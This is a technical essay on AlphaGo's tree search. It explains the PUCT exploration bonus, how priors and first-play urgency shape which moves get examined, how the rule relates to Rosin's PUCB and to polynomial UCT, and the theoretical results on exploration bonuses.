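A distributed version spread the work over many computers. One master machine held the entire tree and selected leaves to evaluate. Other machines ran the networks and played the rollouts for those leaves, and the master backed up the results through the tree. This version also had 40 search threads, but it used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version and had a rating of 3140. A still larger system, with 64 threads, 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, gained only another 28 points. One likely reason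 is that when more simulations run at once, each chooses its path while more of the others are still unfinished.

### From search to move

When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, since a high Q based on only a few visits may be luck. The search simulates moves with a high Q more often, so a lucky Q falls and a good move gains the visits it needs to be chosen.

If the most visited move and the move with the highest Q still differ when time runs out, AlphaGo extends the search. It spends most of its thinking time in the middle of the game. Huang, Coulom and Lin found in *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go* that how a program allocates its time can considerably affect its playing strength.

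AlphaGo reuses part of its search tree from one move to the next. After each move, the new position becomes the root, and the program keeps the tree below it, with all its statistics, and discards the rest. It also keeps searching while the opponent thinks. The program Fuego could already do both (Enzenberger and Müller, 2009). AlphaGo begins its turn with a large tree if the opponent's reply was one it had rated likely, but a surprising reply may leave it with almost nothing to reuse.

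The most visited path down the tree is also AlphaGo's prediction of how the game will continue. In one informal game, Fan Hui did not play the reply that the search predicted, but he said in his commentary afterwards that he preferred the predicted move.

AlphaGo resigns when every move has a Q below −0.8. A winning probability of p corresponds to a Q of 2p − 1, so even the best move then has an estimated chance of winning of less than 10%.

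## How does the exploration bonus decide which moves get examined?

At each position on its way down the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest score, which is the estimated value plus the exploration bonus. In full, the score of a move a is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N_r(s,b)}}{1+N_r(s,a)}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value, P(s, a) the prior and N_r(s, a) the move's rollout count. The sum under the square root adds the counts of all legal moves b, so it equals the number of visits to the position since it joined the tree. The constant c scales the bonus, and Silver and colleagues list it as 5 for the match against Fan Hui. They describe the rule as a variant of PUCT, an older rule for slot-machine problems.

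The main text of their paper describes the bonus as proportional to P/(1 + N), and the square root and the constant appear only in the Methods at the end. The short version is correct, because at any given moment the square root is the same for every move in a position. But a reader who took the missing factor for a fixed number would build a different program. If that number were 5, the bonus of a move with a prior of 0.0001 could never exceed 0.0005, and the search would never try the move if its value started well below the favourite's. With the square root, the bonus of a neglected move keeps rising as the search visits the position, and it eventually makes up for any difference in value.

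According to the paper's Methods section, the bonus counts only rollouts, not value network evaluations. The rollout count includes three virtual losses for every unfinished simulation, so virtual loss lowers the bonus as well as Q. One unfinished simulation cuts the bonus by about three quarters for a move with no finished rollouts, and by less than 1% for a move with 400.

When a position is first added to the tree, all its move counts are zero, so every bonus is zero and the priors have no effect on the first choice. Silver and colleagues do not explain how AlphaGo breaks this tie. A program can avoid the tie by adding 1 to the number under the square root, so that it first chooses the move with the highest prior.

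### What each factor does

Suppose a position has had 100 visits, and one of its moves has a prior of 0.2 and 9 visits. With c at 5, its bonus is 5 × 0.2 × 10 / 10 = 1. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | New bonus |
|---|---|
| Prior from 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 |
| Visits to the position from 100 to 400 | 2 |
| Visits to the move from 9 to 19 | 0.5 |
| Constant c from 5 to 2.5 | 0.5 |

The bonus is proportional to the prior, so if the policy network assigns one move ten times the probability of another, that move gets ten times the bonus for the same number of visits. UCB1 has no such factor, so it treats all untried moves alike.

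A move's own visits reduce its bonus faster in AlphaGo's rule than in UCB1. Four times as many visits halve UCB1's bonus but cut AlphaGo's to about a quarter. UCB1 also has to try every move once before it can compare them, which in Go would take about 250 visits at each position, more than most positions in the tree ever get. AlphaGo's rule adds 1 to the visit count in the denominator, so an untried move has a finite bonus and the search can pass over it for as long as other moves score higher.

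The bonus also rises with the square root of the total visits to the position, so each time the search picks one move, the bonus of every other move goes up a little. If a move keeps receiving the same share of the visits, its bonus shrinks, because the denominator, which grows with the move's own visits, grows faster than the square root. If the position's visits go from 100 to 10,000 and the move's own visits from 9 to 999, the bonus falls from 1 to 0.1.

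The constant c sets the weight of the exploration bonus relative to Q. Its effect depends on the scale of the values. If they ran from 0 to 1 instead of AlphaGo's −1 to 1, the differences between moves would be half as large, and the same c would make the search explore more widely. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, takes AlphaGo's c of 5 to mean that it explores considerably more than earlier Go programs. This is true only of moves to which the policy network gives a high prior. For a move with a prior of 0.01, c times the prior is 0.05, which leaves very little exploration. Wu reports that KataGo, whose rule has the same form, uses a constant of 1.1.

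### How visits follow the priors

Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all three always have the same Q. Then only the bonuses matter, and the search picks the move with the largest P/(1 + N). If A gets the first visit, the search continues with B, A, C, A, B and A. After these seven visits, A has four, B has two and C has one. Adding 1 to each gives 5, 3 and 2, which is the ratio of the priors. The visits stay close to this ratio as long as the values are equal.

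So the priors act as a default plan for dividing up the search, and the search departs from this plan only when it finds differences in value. The same reasoning shows how far it departs. Each visit to a move lowers that move's bonus, so the search keeps pulling the highest score back down towards the others. The moves it visits regularly end up with nearly equal scores. If α is this common score, then

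$$1+N(s,a) \approx \frac{c\,P(s,a)\,\sqrt{N(s)}}{\alpha - Q(s,a)}$$

where N(s) is the number of visits to the position. A move gets twice as many visits if its prior is twice as high, or if its value is half as far below α. When all values are equal, the denominators are equal as well, and the visits are proportional to the priors.

Grill and colleagues (2020) derived this relation in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They show that the visits follow the policy that maximises expected value minus a penalty for straying from the priors. The weight of the penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N(s), so the priors dominate early in the search and the values dominate later. As the search continues, α falls towards the highest Q, and the best move receives almost all the visits.

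Visits come in whole numbers, so they can match this solution only approximately. Grill and colleagues add one visit to every move when they compute the shares of visits. If the solution stayed fixed, each move's share would differ from it by at most (K − 1)/(K + N(s)), where K is the number of legal moves. With 250 moves, this limit is 2.4 percentage points after 10,000 visits. After 100 visits it is 71 points, too loose to be useful.

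### Square root against logarithm

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, write AlphaGo's bonus and UCB1's in the same notation. If a move gets no new visits while visits to its position rise from 10,000 to 1,000,000, UCB1 raises the move's bonus by 22%, and AlphaGo's rule multiplies it by ten.

An example shows what this does to the search. Take a position with two moves and values on a scale from 0 to 1. The favourite has a prior of 0.9, and its rival has a prior of 0.1 and a value that is 0.1 lower. The constant c is 5. Both values stay fixed, which a real search would not guarantee. Since the two scores stay nearly equal, the rival's bonus must exceed the favourite's by 0.1. For AlphaGo's rule, this means

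$$\frac{0.5\sqrt{N}}{1+n} = 0.1 + \frac{4.5\sqrt{N}}{1+N-n}$$

where n is the number of visits to the rival. For UCB1, which ignores the priors, it means

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}} = 0.1 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N-n}}$$

At 10,000 visits, the first equation holds when n is about 340. The rival's bonus is then 50/341, or 0.147, and the favourite's is 450/9,661, or 0.047. Solving both equations for several sizes of search gives the number of visits to the rival:

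| Visits to the position | AlphaGo's rule | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 340 | 880 |
| 100,000 | 1,380 | 1,730 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,780 | 2,490 |

AlphaGo's rule explores less than UCB1 at first, but more after about 190,000 visits. In a very long search, the favourite's bonus becomes negligible, and the rival's visits approach 5√N under AlphaGo's rule and 200 ln N under UCB1. Other constants would move the crossing point, but AlphaGo's rule would still eventually explore more, because a square root outgrows a logarithm.

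The rival move gets few early visits because of its low prior, not because of the square root. If both moves had a prior of 0.5, AlphaGo's rule would give the rival about 1,910 of the first 10,000 visits, more than twice as many as UCB1 would. The rule saves effort only when the policy network is right about which move is worse. When the network is wrong, the growing bonus corrects the mistake sooner than a logarithmic one would, though the correction can still take a long time.

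This insurance requires more visits to the inferior move. After a million total visits, AlphaGo's rule has visited that move nearly twice as often as UCB1 has, and the rule's regret is nearly twice as large. But the inferior move still receives a small share of the search, with 3.4% of the first 10,000 visits and less than 0.5% of the first million.

The example also overstates how much AlphaGo explored. On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to 1, the same difference in winning chances is 0.2, not 0.1. With c still at 5, the rival move would get about 200 of the first 10,000 visits, and the crossing point would move to just over a million. A five-second search on a single machine ran at most about 200,000 rollouts, so for a pair of moves like these, AlphaGo's rule would explore less than the classical one throughout the search.

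### A move with almost no prior

A very low prior has a much larger effect than the 0.1 in this example. Suppose a move has a prior of 0.0001, which is roughly what AlphaGo gave two celebrated moves in the match against Lee Sedol. Another move has nearly all the rest of the prior. The search has never tried the unlikely move, so it has to assume some value for it, and here that value is 0.1 below the favourite's. The move gets its first visit when its bonus exceeds the favourite's by 0.1:

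$$0.0005\sqrt{N} = 0.1 + \frac{5\sqrt{N}}{1+N}$$

For large N, the last term is close to 5/√N, which turns this into a quadratic equation for √N. The solution is √N ≈ 241, so the search doesn't try the move until the position has had about 58,000 visits. UCB1 would have tried every legal move, including this one, within the first 250 or so.

Under the same assumptions, the wait is about 120 visits for a prior of 0.01, 1,900 for 0.001, and 4.2 million for 0.00001. Each tenfold drop in the prior lengthens the wait by a larger factor than the last, and this factor approaches 100. Because the bonus grows only with the square root of the visits, making up for a prior that is ten times lower takes a hundred times as many visits.

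The search eventually examines every move whose prior is above zero, however low. *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026), which uses the same rule outside games, includes a proof. Suppose the search keeps returning to a position but never visits some move more than M times. The move's bonus is then at least cP√N / (1 + M), which rises without limit as N grows. The values are bounded, and the bonuses of the moves that the search keeps choosing grow more slowly than √N, so the neglected move must eventually have the highest score, which contradicts the assumption. The proof requires only that the set of moves does not change and that the search never ends, so it guarantees much less for a program with limited time.

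It is uncertain how many visits a position needs before AlphaGo first examines an unlikely move, because the temperature setting may either flatten or sharpen the policy network's probabilities. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.0001 and the favourite has nearly all the rest. If the setting flattens the probabilities, the stored prior is about 0.002 and the first visit to the move comes after about 740 visits to the position, so AlphaGo would examine such moves routinely. If it sharpens them, the prior is about one in a million and the first visit comes after about 350 million, so AlphaGo would almost never examine them.

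### What is an untried move worth?

The wait also depends on the value that the search assumes for a move it hasn't tried. With a prior of 0.0001, c at 5 and a favourite that has nearly all the prior, the first visit comes at these points:

| Assumed value of the untried move | Visits to the position before the first try |
|---|---|
| 0.1 above the favourite's | 1,700 |
| Equal to the favourite's | 10,000 |
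| 0.1 below | 58,000 |
| 0.2 below | 179,000 |
| 0.5 below | 1,020,000 |

An untried move has no results to average, so the search has to assume a value for it. Silver and colleagues do not give the value AlphaGo assumed. According to *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cazenave, 2021), it was 0, the value of an even game.

With a fixed value like this, the breadth of the search depends on who is ahead. Suppose the favourite has a Q of 0.5, a 75% chance of winning. Every untried move then looks much worse, and a move with a prior of 0.0001 is not tried until after a million visits. If the favourite's Q is −0.5, every untried move looks much better, and after about 100 visits to the favourite the search starts trying all the other legal moves one after another, including the absurd ones. A player who is ahead therefore searches too narrowly, and a player who is behind searches too widely to see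 far ahead. Cazenave describes both problems.

Cazenave also measured how the value assumed for untried moves affects playing strength in Go, using a modern neural network and 400 games for each setting. One version of the program assumed 0, and its opponent assumed the average result so far at the position. The version that assumed 0 won 13% of its games with 32 evaluations a move and less than 2% with 256. A third version, which assumed the value of the best move tried so far, won 38% and 32% against the version that assumed the average.

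These differences are large, but they do not show how much AlphaGo lost, because its searches were hundreds of times longer and rollouts supplied half of its evaluation. A longer search probably does not remove the problem, though. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) calls the assumed value a "nontrivial choice" because a growing tree always has new positions at its edges where most moves are still untried.

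Programmers call the assumed value first-play urgency, and later programs have chosen it in different ways. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of game-playing algorithms, describes a program that averages the values of the moves already tried and one imagined loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, three moves worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would give an untried move a value of 0.375. KataGo starts from the value of the position itself and subtracts up to 0.2. It subtracts more when the moves already tried hold a larger share of the prior, since the remaining moves are then less likely to be good. In both programs, the assumed value rises and falls with the position, which avoids the worst effects of a fixed 0. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the chess program Leela Chess Zero also gives unvisited moves an assumed value in place of Q.

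### How a wrong prior hides a good move

None of these choices uses any information about the untried move itself. Until the first visit, a move's score is an assumed value plus a bonus based on the prior, so the search takes just as long to try a winning move as a blunder with the same prior. Evidence can correct a wrong prior, but the prior determines when the search starts to collect that evidence.

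Wu observed that even when the search does visit a good move, the first evaluation is sometimes bad, which keeps the search from returning to it. In the example with a wait of 58,000 visits, suppose the first evaluation puts the move 0.3 below the favourite. The move's value is now lower than before and the visit has halved its bonus, so the second visit comes only after about 1.5 million visits to the position.

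The danger is greater further down the tree. The root might get the 58,000 visits needed, but a position two moves later may get only a tenth of the root's visits. If the hidden move is the opponent's best reply, the search will overrate the line that leads to it. A player can then choose a losing move without having considered the refutation.

*Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes a test position in which a program's search missed the only saving move. In crazyhouse, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. White was far ahead in material, but Black was threatening checkmate in two ways, and White could save the game only by dropping a knight on e6 and then finding several more exact moves. The policy network of CrazyAra, the program in the study, ranked the knight drop 53rd of 73 legal moves, with a probability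 of 0.0000269. CrazyAra's selection rule has the same form as AlphaGo's, with a constant that starts at 2.5 and grows slowly. The standard version of the search did not try the knight drop once in more than 10,000 simulations.

The value assumed for untried moves probably did as much harm here as the prior. In this test, CrazyAra raised the priors of all moves at the root equally. If the increase was as large as the random noise it normally adds, the knight drop had a prior of about 0.0034, more than a hundred times what the network had given it. But CrazyAra gave untried moves a value of −1, the same as a loss. If the favourite had a value near 0, the search would take roughly 10,000 visits to try the knight drop, even with the higher prior.

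Its developers had also tested counting unexamined moves as draws. The search then explored too much, especially in bad positions, where unexamined moves looked better than examined ones. To limit this, they had the program permanently discard moves that had a very low prior and did not look better than the position they came from. In long games, this removed a key move that would have stopped a checkmate.

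Several changes brought the knight drop into the search earlier. The most effective was to raise the priors of all moves that give check, including the knight drop. The move's value was high after its first few visits, then fell because the search followed it up with the wrong moves. It recovered to about 0.6 only once the search had found White's correct answer to each of Black's defences.

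## Where did the bonus come from, and what does the P in PUCT stand for?

Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo's selection rule "a variant of the PUCT algorithm" and cite a paper by the computer scientist Christopher Rosin. But Rosin's paper describes an algorithm called PUCB and never uses the name PUCT. Another paper, which they do not cite, defines an algorithm called PUCT, but that algorithm does not use priors, and neither paper contains AlphaGo's formula.

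### Rosin's predictor

Go programmers combined move predictions with UCB1 years before AlphaGo. Rémi Coulom ranked the moves in each position and started the search with only the best ones, adding the others much later. In 2007 Guillaume Chaslot and four co-authors proposed progressive bias, which adds a term based on Go knowledge to each move's estimated value. Both methods were rules of thumb without a regret bound like UCB1's.

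In *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, Rosin (2009) looked for a rule that uses predictions and has such a bound. He presented the paper at a conference in 2010, and a journal version with small simulation experiments followed in 2011. The player again faces K slot machines, but before the first play, a predictor gives each machine i a positive weight M_i as a hint. The weights add up to 1 and stay fixed. In Go, the machines are the legal moves in one position, and the weights come from a quick assessment of the board.

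PUCB, short for "Predictor + UCB", always plays the machine with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{3 \ln t}{2 s_i}} - \frac{2}{M_i}\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{t}}$$

where t is the number of the current play and s_i is how often the player has tried machine i. The first two terms are UCB1 with a slightly smaller constant. The third is a penalty, which is large for machines with a low weight and fades as t grows:

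| Weight | Penalty at play 100 | at play 10,000 | at play 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.61 | 0.074 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 6.1 | 0.74 |

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 43 keeps the player from choosing a machine for a long time. PUCB also treats an untried machine as if it had an average payoff of 1 and no bonus, so the player doesn't have to try every machine once, as they would under UCB1.

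### What the theorem guarantees

Rosin proved that the regret of PUCB after n plays is at most

$$17\,\frac{1}{M_*}\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

where M_* is the weight of the best machine. This looks worse than UCB1's logarithmic regret, but UCB1's bound also depends on the gaps between the machines. Rosin asked what happens if an adversary chooses the gaps to do the most damage over n plays. Suppose every inferior machine falls short of the best by Δ. Leaving constants aside, UCB1 loses about K ln n / Δ in telling the machines apart, but it can never lose more than nΔ in total. The two limits meet when Δ is √(K ln n / n), and the regret is then about √(K n ln n).

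In the worst case, UCB1's regret grows with √K, where K is the number of machines. PUCB's bound replaces √K with 1/M_*, where M_* is the weight the predictor gives the best machine. If the machines are 250 possible moves, √K is about 16. Ignoring constants, PUCB then has the better bound if the predictor gives the best move a weight above 1/16, or about 6%.

The proof relies on the weights adding up to 1, so only a few machines can have a high weight. If the best machine has a weight of 0.25, at most eight machines have more than half that weight, and PUCB explores these much as UCB1 would. All the others have at least twice the best machine's penalty, which limits how often the player tries them. Together they add no more than 3√(n ln n) to the regret, however many there are.

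The guarantee is weak for searches of realistic length. Regret after n plays can never exceed n, because each play adds at most 1. For M_* = 0.25, the theorem's bound is larger than n until about 50,000 plays, so it is uninformative before then. Rosin notes that the constant of 17 is loose.

The bound is also weak when the weights are uniform and so carry no information. Each weight is then 1/K, and the bound becomes 17K√(n ln n), which grows faster with K than UCB1's. Rosin fixed this with a second theorem, for weights that don't have to add up to 1. If every machine gets a weight of 1/√K, the bound matches UCB1's up to a constant. When all weights are equal, the penalties are equal too and cancel out. PUCB therefore makes exactly the same choices with weights of 1/K as with 1/√K, so the problem was in the first bound and not in the rule.

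Another modification mixes some uniform weight into the predictions so that regret eventually grows only logarithmically, if the gaps are large enough. With 250 moves and gaps of 0.1, the theorem applies only after about 380 billion plays.

Rosin also worked out how to turn probabilities into weights. If the predictor knows the probability P_i that each machine is the best, the average bound is smallest when M_i is proportional to the square root of P_i. A move with a 64% chance of being best should therefore get 8 times the weight of a move with a 1% chance, not 64 times. AlphaGo's temperature setting, if it flattens the priors, has a similar effect, with an exponent of 0.67 rather than Rosin's 0.5. Silver and colleagues do not give this effect as a reason for the setting.

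### Polynomial exploration

In the second line of work, the P stands for "polynomial". Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud (2013), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*, define PUCT as "Polynomial Upper Confidence Trees". They wanted a tree search for problems with random outcomes and infinitely many possible actions. One of their examples is deciding how much electricity to draw from two reservoirs and five power plants while demand varies. No search can try every action in such a problem, so theirs adds new ones gradually. After n visits to a state, it has sampled about n^α actions, where α is less than 1. Among these, it usually picks the action with the highest value of

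$$\hat{V}(z,a) + \sqrt{\frac{n(z)^{e}}{n(z,a)}}$$

where V̂(z, a) is the average result of action a in state z, n(z) is the number of visits to the state and n(z, a) the number of times the search has chosen the action. A power of the visit count replaces UCB1's logarithm. In their theorem, the exponent e depends on the depth in the tree and is always below 1/2.

Auger and colleagues proved that this search is consistent, meaning that as simulations accumulate, the estimated value of each state approaches its true value under the best decisions, and the most visited action at the root approaches the best one. The guaranteed rate is extremely slow. For a problem d decisions deep, the error at the root shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(10d)), where n is the number of simulations. Halving the error takes about a thousand times as many simulations when d is 1, and about 10^15 times as many when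 d is 5.

The power of n helps the proof because it guarantees each sampled action a number of visits that is a power of the total, which is enough to make the estimate of its value reliable with overwhelming probability. A logarithm would guarantee far fewer visits. But Auger and colleagues did not show that a logarithmic bonus fails, and they write that they do not know whether similar results hold without the polynomial one. Their experiments do not settle this either, because they set α and e by hand and added a policy prepared in advance.

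Polynomial bonuses existed before this name for them. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) had tried √(√N / n), where N is the number of visits to the parent and n is the number of visits to the move. This is the same bonus with e equal to 1/2. They wanted more exploration because UCT can take an extremely long time to find a good branch that looks bad at first.

### How AlphaGo's rule compares

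N and n mean the same thing in every rule in the table. The last column shows how much a move's bonus grows when the parent's visits rise from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and the move gets none of the added visits.

| Rule | Added to the average | Role of predictions | Growth of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | √(2 ln N / n) | none | 1.2 times |
| PUCB | √(3 ln N / 2n) − (2/M)√(ln N / N) | subtracts a penalty | 1.2 times |
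| Coquelin and Munos | √(√N / n) | none | 3.2 times |
| Auger and colleagues | √(N^e / n) | none | less than 3.2 times |
| AlphaGo | c P √N / (1 + n) | multiplies the bonus | 10 times |

AlphaGo's rule uses predictions, as PUCB does, and its bonus grows as a power of N, as in the two polynomial rules. But it grows much faster than their bonuses, which rise at most with the fourth root of N. It also shrinks faster as the move itself gets more visits.

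The factor √N / (1 + n) is Coquelin and Munos's bonus without the outer square root and with 1 added to the denominator. Silver and colleagues thank Rémi Munos for "helpful discussions and advice". They do not say what the advice was about and do not cite the 2007 report, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Silver and colleagues describe Rosin's method as biasing "the bonus term towards high-probability moves", which fits AlphaGo's rule better than Rosin's. The bonus in Rosin's rule, PUCB, does not depend on the predictor. PUCB has a separate penalty term, which shrinks over time for every machine, whether or not the player tries it. In AlphaGo's rule, the prior scales the bonus throughout the search.

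One might expect PUCB to forgive a bad prediction sooner, since its penalty fades, but it takes far longer. In the earlier example of a move with a prior of 0.0001 and a favourite with nearly all the rest, AlphaGo's search first tried the move after about 58,000 visits. Under PUCB the move starts with a perfect average of 1. Suppose that the favourite averages 0.6. The player then first tries the unlikely move when

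$$1 - \frac{2}{0.0001}\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{t}} > 0.6$$

approximately, which takes about 62 billion plays. With the square-root weights that Rosin recommends, the move's weight rises to about 0.01, and the wait falls to just under 4 million plays. A program that used PUCB unchanged could hardly ever correct a policy network that had dismissed a good move. Rosin himself wrote that it remained to be seen whether PUCB could work in a full application like Go.

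### The name

The simplest explanation of the name is that PUCT is PUCB applied to trees, just as UCT is UCB applied to trees, and the P stands for "predictor". The citation of Rosin supports this reading, as does the Chessprogramming wiki's *Christopher D. Rosin*, which reports that Rosin used an improvement of UCT "dubbed PUCT" in his Go program, Greenpeep, and that AlphaGo used a variation of it.

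Silver and colleagues never spell out PUCT, and others interpret the P in different ways. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, part of Leela Chess Zero's documentation, expands it as "predictive". Cazenave reads it as "prior" in an article on automatically generated exploration terms. *PRIMA* (2022), which describes a program for multi-step reasoning, reads it as "probabilistic" and credits Rosin. A fourth reading, "polynomial", describes how AlphaGo's bonus grows, but it is the only one that doesn't refer to the policy network.

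Sheppard (2018), in *PUCT formula*, a thread on the computer-go mailing list, asked which formula DeepMind had used, since the published one matched neither Rosin's nor the one in Teytaud's paper. Gian-Carlo Pascutto replied that he had tried both Rosin's rule and DeepMind's and saw little difference in strength after tuning. But Martin Müller, one of Fuego's developers, reported that his colleague Chenjun Xiao had first tried an additive term like Rosin's, which did not work well, and then a bonus of cP√(log N / (1 + n)), which did. They had published the second formula in 2016 as a variant of the PUCT that AlphaGo used, although it has a logarithm and AlphaGo's does not. Neither Pascutto nor Müller gave win rates, and Xiao never tested AlphaGo's own formula.

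Pascutto joked that the missing logarithm might be a mistake that DeepMind had copied from paper to paper. Sheppard checked the papers on AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, found the same formula in all three and concluded that an error was unlikely. He wondered whether the faster decay helps a program that learns from short searches of about 800 simulations, which can end before the search shifts away from the move it tried first. That might explain why DeepMind kept the formula, but not why DeepMind originally chose it, because the original AlphaGo did not use tree search in training.

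### The missing derivation

Silver and colleagues state the formula without deriving it. Four years later, *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, a paper by other DeepMind researchers, called it "handcrafted". A footnote, citing Rosin, says the formula could be seen as "loosely inspired by bandits" but adapted to include a prior. That description is odd, because Rosin's rule already included a predictor's weights. The paper itself explains the formula as a trade-off between value and closeness to the priors, but this is a justification after the fact.

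Weichart (2025) writes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that nobody has presented a complete proof linking AlphaGo's rule to PUCB, and that researchers generally assume DeepMind found the rule by experiment. Müller had similarly said on the mailing list that many people had tried many combinations of knowledge and decay, but that he had never read a systematic comparison or a principled argument for any one of them.

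Weichart's own method narrows down what is unexplained. It adds a prior to a rule that has none, in four steps:

1. Rewrite the bonus in terms of each move's share of the visits.
2. Treat that bonus as the slope of a penalty on uneven shares.
3. Replace the penalty with one for straying from the prior.
4. Take the slope again to get the new bonus.

In effect, this divides each move's share of the visits by its prior wherever the share appears in the bonus. Applied to UCB1, the method gives c√(P ln N / (1 + n)), which keeps the logarithm and puts the prior under the square root. It gives AlphaGo's rule only if it starts from c√N / (1 + n). The method therefore explains why the rule multiplies by the prior, but not where the factor √N / (1 + n) comes from.

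## Does theory support a polynomial bonus?

Theory supports a bonus that grows as a power of the visit count, but it does not cover AlphaGo's formula. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found an error in the 2006 proof for UCT and showed that a polynomial bonus repairs it. Their theorem does not cover the exponents AlphaGo used or its use of a prior. On some trees, AlphaGo's rule takes far longer than an exhaustive search to find the best line, although UCT, whose bonus is logarithmic, does even worse.

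### The gap in the UCT proof

UCB1's bonus is a margin of error for independent draws from a fixed distribution. In a search tree, a move's payoffs are not independent and their distribution changes, because the search uses earlier payoffs to choose the replies that follow the move.

Kocsis and Szepesvári handled this by working up from the bottom of the tree. At the lowest level the payoffs are independent, so the analysis of UCB1 applies. They then claimed that the average payoff at such a position also stays close to its expected value, with large deviations exponentially unlikely. If so, choosing a move one level up is the same kind of problem with a larger constant, and the argument can be repeated up to the root.

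The proof breaks down at the exponential claim. According to Shah and colleagues, this claim rests on a lemma that requires successive terms of a sequence to be conditionally independent, and the terms in the proof are not. They cite Szepesvári himself as judging the proof incomplete. *POLY-HOOT* (2020), a paper on search with continuous actions, calls the assumption "unrealistic".

The claim is unproved and probably false, because it fails even for ordinary slot machines. Suppose machine A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while machine B always pays 0.5. If A pays nothing on its first k plays, its average is 0, and a player following UCB1 will not return to it until its bonus, √(2 ln N / k), exceeds 0.5, which cannot happen before ln N reaches k/8, where N is the total number of plays. So if A's first 8 ln N plays all pay nothing, the player spends nearly all N plays on B and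 earns about 0.1 less on each than A pays on average. The probability of this is 0.4^(8 ln N), or about N^(−7.3).

This is tiny, but it shrinks only as a power of N. Doubling N divides it by about 160, whereas doubling N would square a probability that shrank exponentially. Audibert and colleagues established the general condition in 2009, and Shah, Xie and Xu give it in the journal version of their paper, *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022). Under UCB1, regret concentrates only polynomially if the best machine sometimes pays less than the second-best machine's average. Salomon and Audibert showed in 2011 that no strategy can improve on this in general unless it knows the number of plays in advance.

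Despite the gap, UCT still finds the right value eventually in a finite tree. The averages at the bottom of the tree settle as visits accumulate. UCT keeps returning to every move, and so does AlphaGo's rule as long as no prior is zero, but an inferior move receives an ever smaller share of the visits. The average at a position therefore approaches the value of its best move, and the same reasoning applies one level up. This argument gives no estimate of how long the process takes, which the exponential claim should have supplied.

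### A bonus for heavier tails

Shah and colleagues started from a weaker assumption, which they could carry from one level of the tree to the next. They assumed that the average of n payoffs differs from its long-run value by z/n^(1−η) or more with probability at most β/z^ξ. The exponent η lies between 1/2 and 1, and is 1/2 for independent draws. A larger ξ means big errors are rarer.

The bonus should be large enough that the true value exceeds the average plus the bonus only with some small probability, say N^(−α), where N is the number of visits to the position. Setting β/z^ξ equal to N^(−α) and solving for z gives

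$$\frac{\beta^{1/\xi}\,N^{\alpha/\xi}}{n^{1-\eta}}$$

The same calculation with an exponential tail gives UCB1's √(2 ln N / n). The logarithm therefore comes from the exponential tail, and a polynomial tail gives a power of N instead. Choosing α = ξη(1−η) keeps η the same at every level and makes the bonus proportional to N^(η(1−η)) / n^(1−η). With η = 1/2, this is N^(1/4)/n^(1/2), the bonus that Coquelin and Munos tried in 2007.

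For a search that looks H moves ahead, the theorem bounds the error of the estimated value after T simulations:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat V_T]-V^*\right| \le \gamma^H\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T^{\eta-1}\right)$$

Here V* is the true value and ε₀ the largest error of the evaluations at the leaves. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term shrinks fastest when η is 1/2, in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many simulations. This is slower than the ln(T)/T that Kocsis and Szepesvári had claimed. The rate is slower because the search explores more. If a move falls short of the best by Δ, the search keeps visiting it until the bonus has shrunk to about Δ, which takes about √N/Δ² visits. Those visits lower the average, and their share of the total falls only as 1/√N.

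The constant β^(1/ξ) in front of the bonus is too large for the theorem to be of use in writing a program. At each level up the tree, ξ falls to ξ/4 − 1. For a tree ten moves deep, the theorem's conditions require ξ to be above 2.4 million at the bottom. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a constant of about 470 there. In the proof, each step up the tree at least squares this constant. With two moves that differ by 0.1 in value, it reaches hundreds of millions after one step. A search with such a bonus would examine all moves about equally for any realistic number of simulations.

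### How far the theorem reaches AlphaGo

Shah and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero, which used the same selection rule as AlphaGo, had a bonus that scales as N^(1/2)/n. They call this "qualitatively similar" to what their result suggests, but it does not fit their formula, which divides N^(η(1−η)) by n^(1−η). The theorem requires η to be at least 1/2, so the exponent of n can be at most 1/2 and the exponent of N at most 1/4. Their result for a single bandit allows more combinations, but it requires the exponent of N to be smaller than 1−η, which is at most 1/2, so AlphaGo's exponents of 1/2 for N and 1 for n are still too large.

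Under both rules, visits to an inferior move in a long search grow with √N rather than logarithmically. But in the earlier example, where a rival move has a prior of 0.1 and a value 0.1 below the favourite's, AlphaGo's rule gave the rival 4,780 of the first million visits, while the theorem's bonus, with its constant set to 1, gives it about 57,000.

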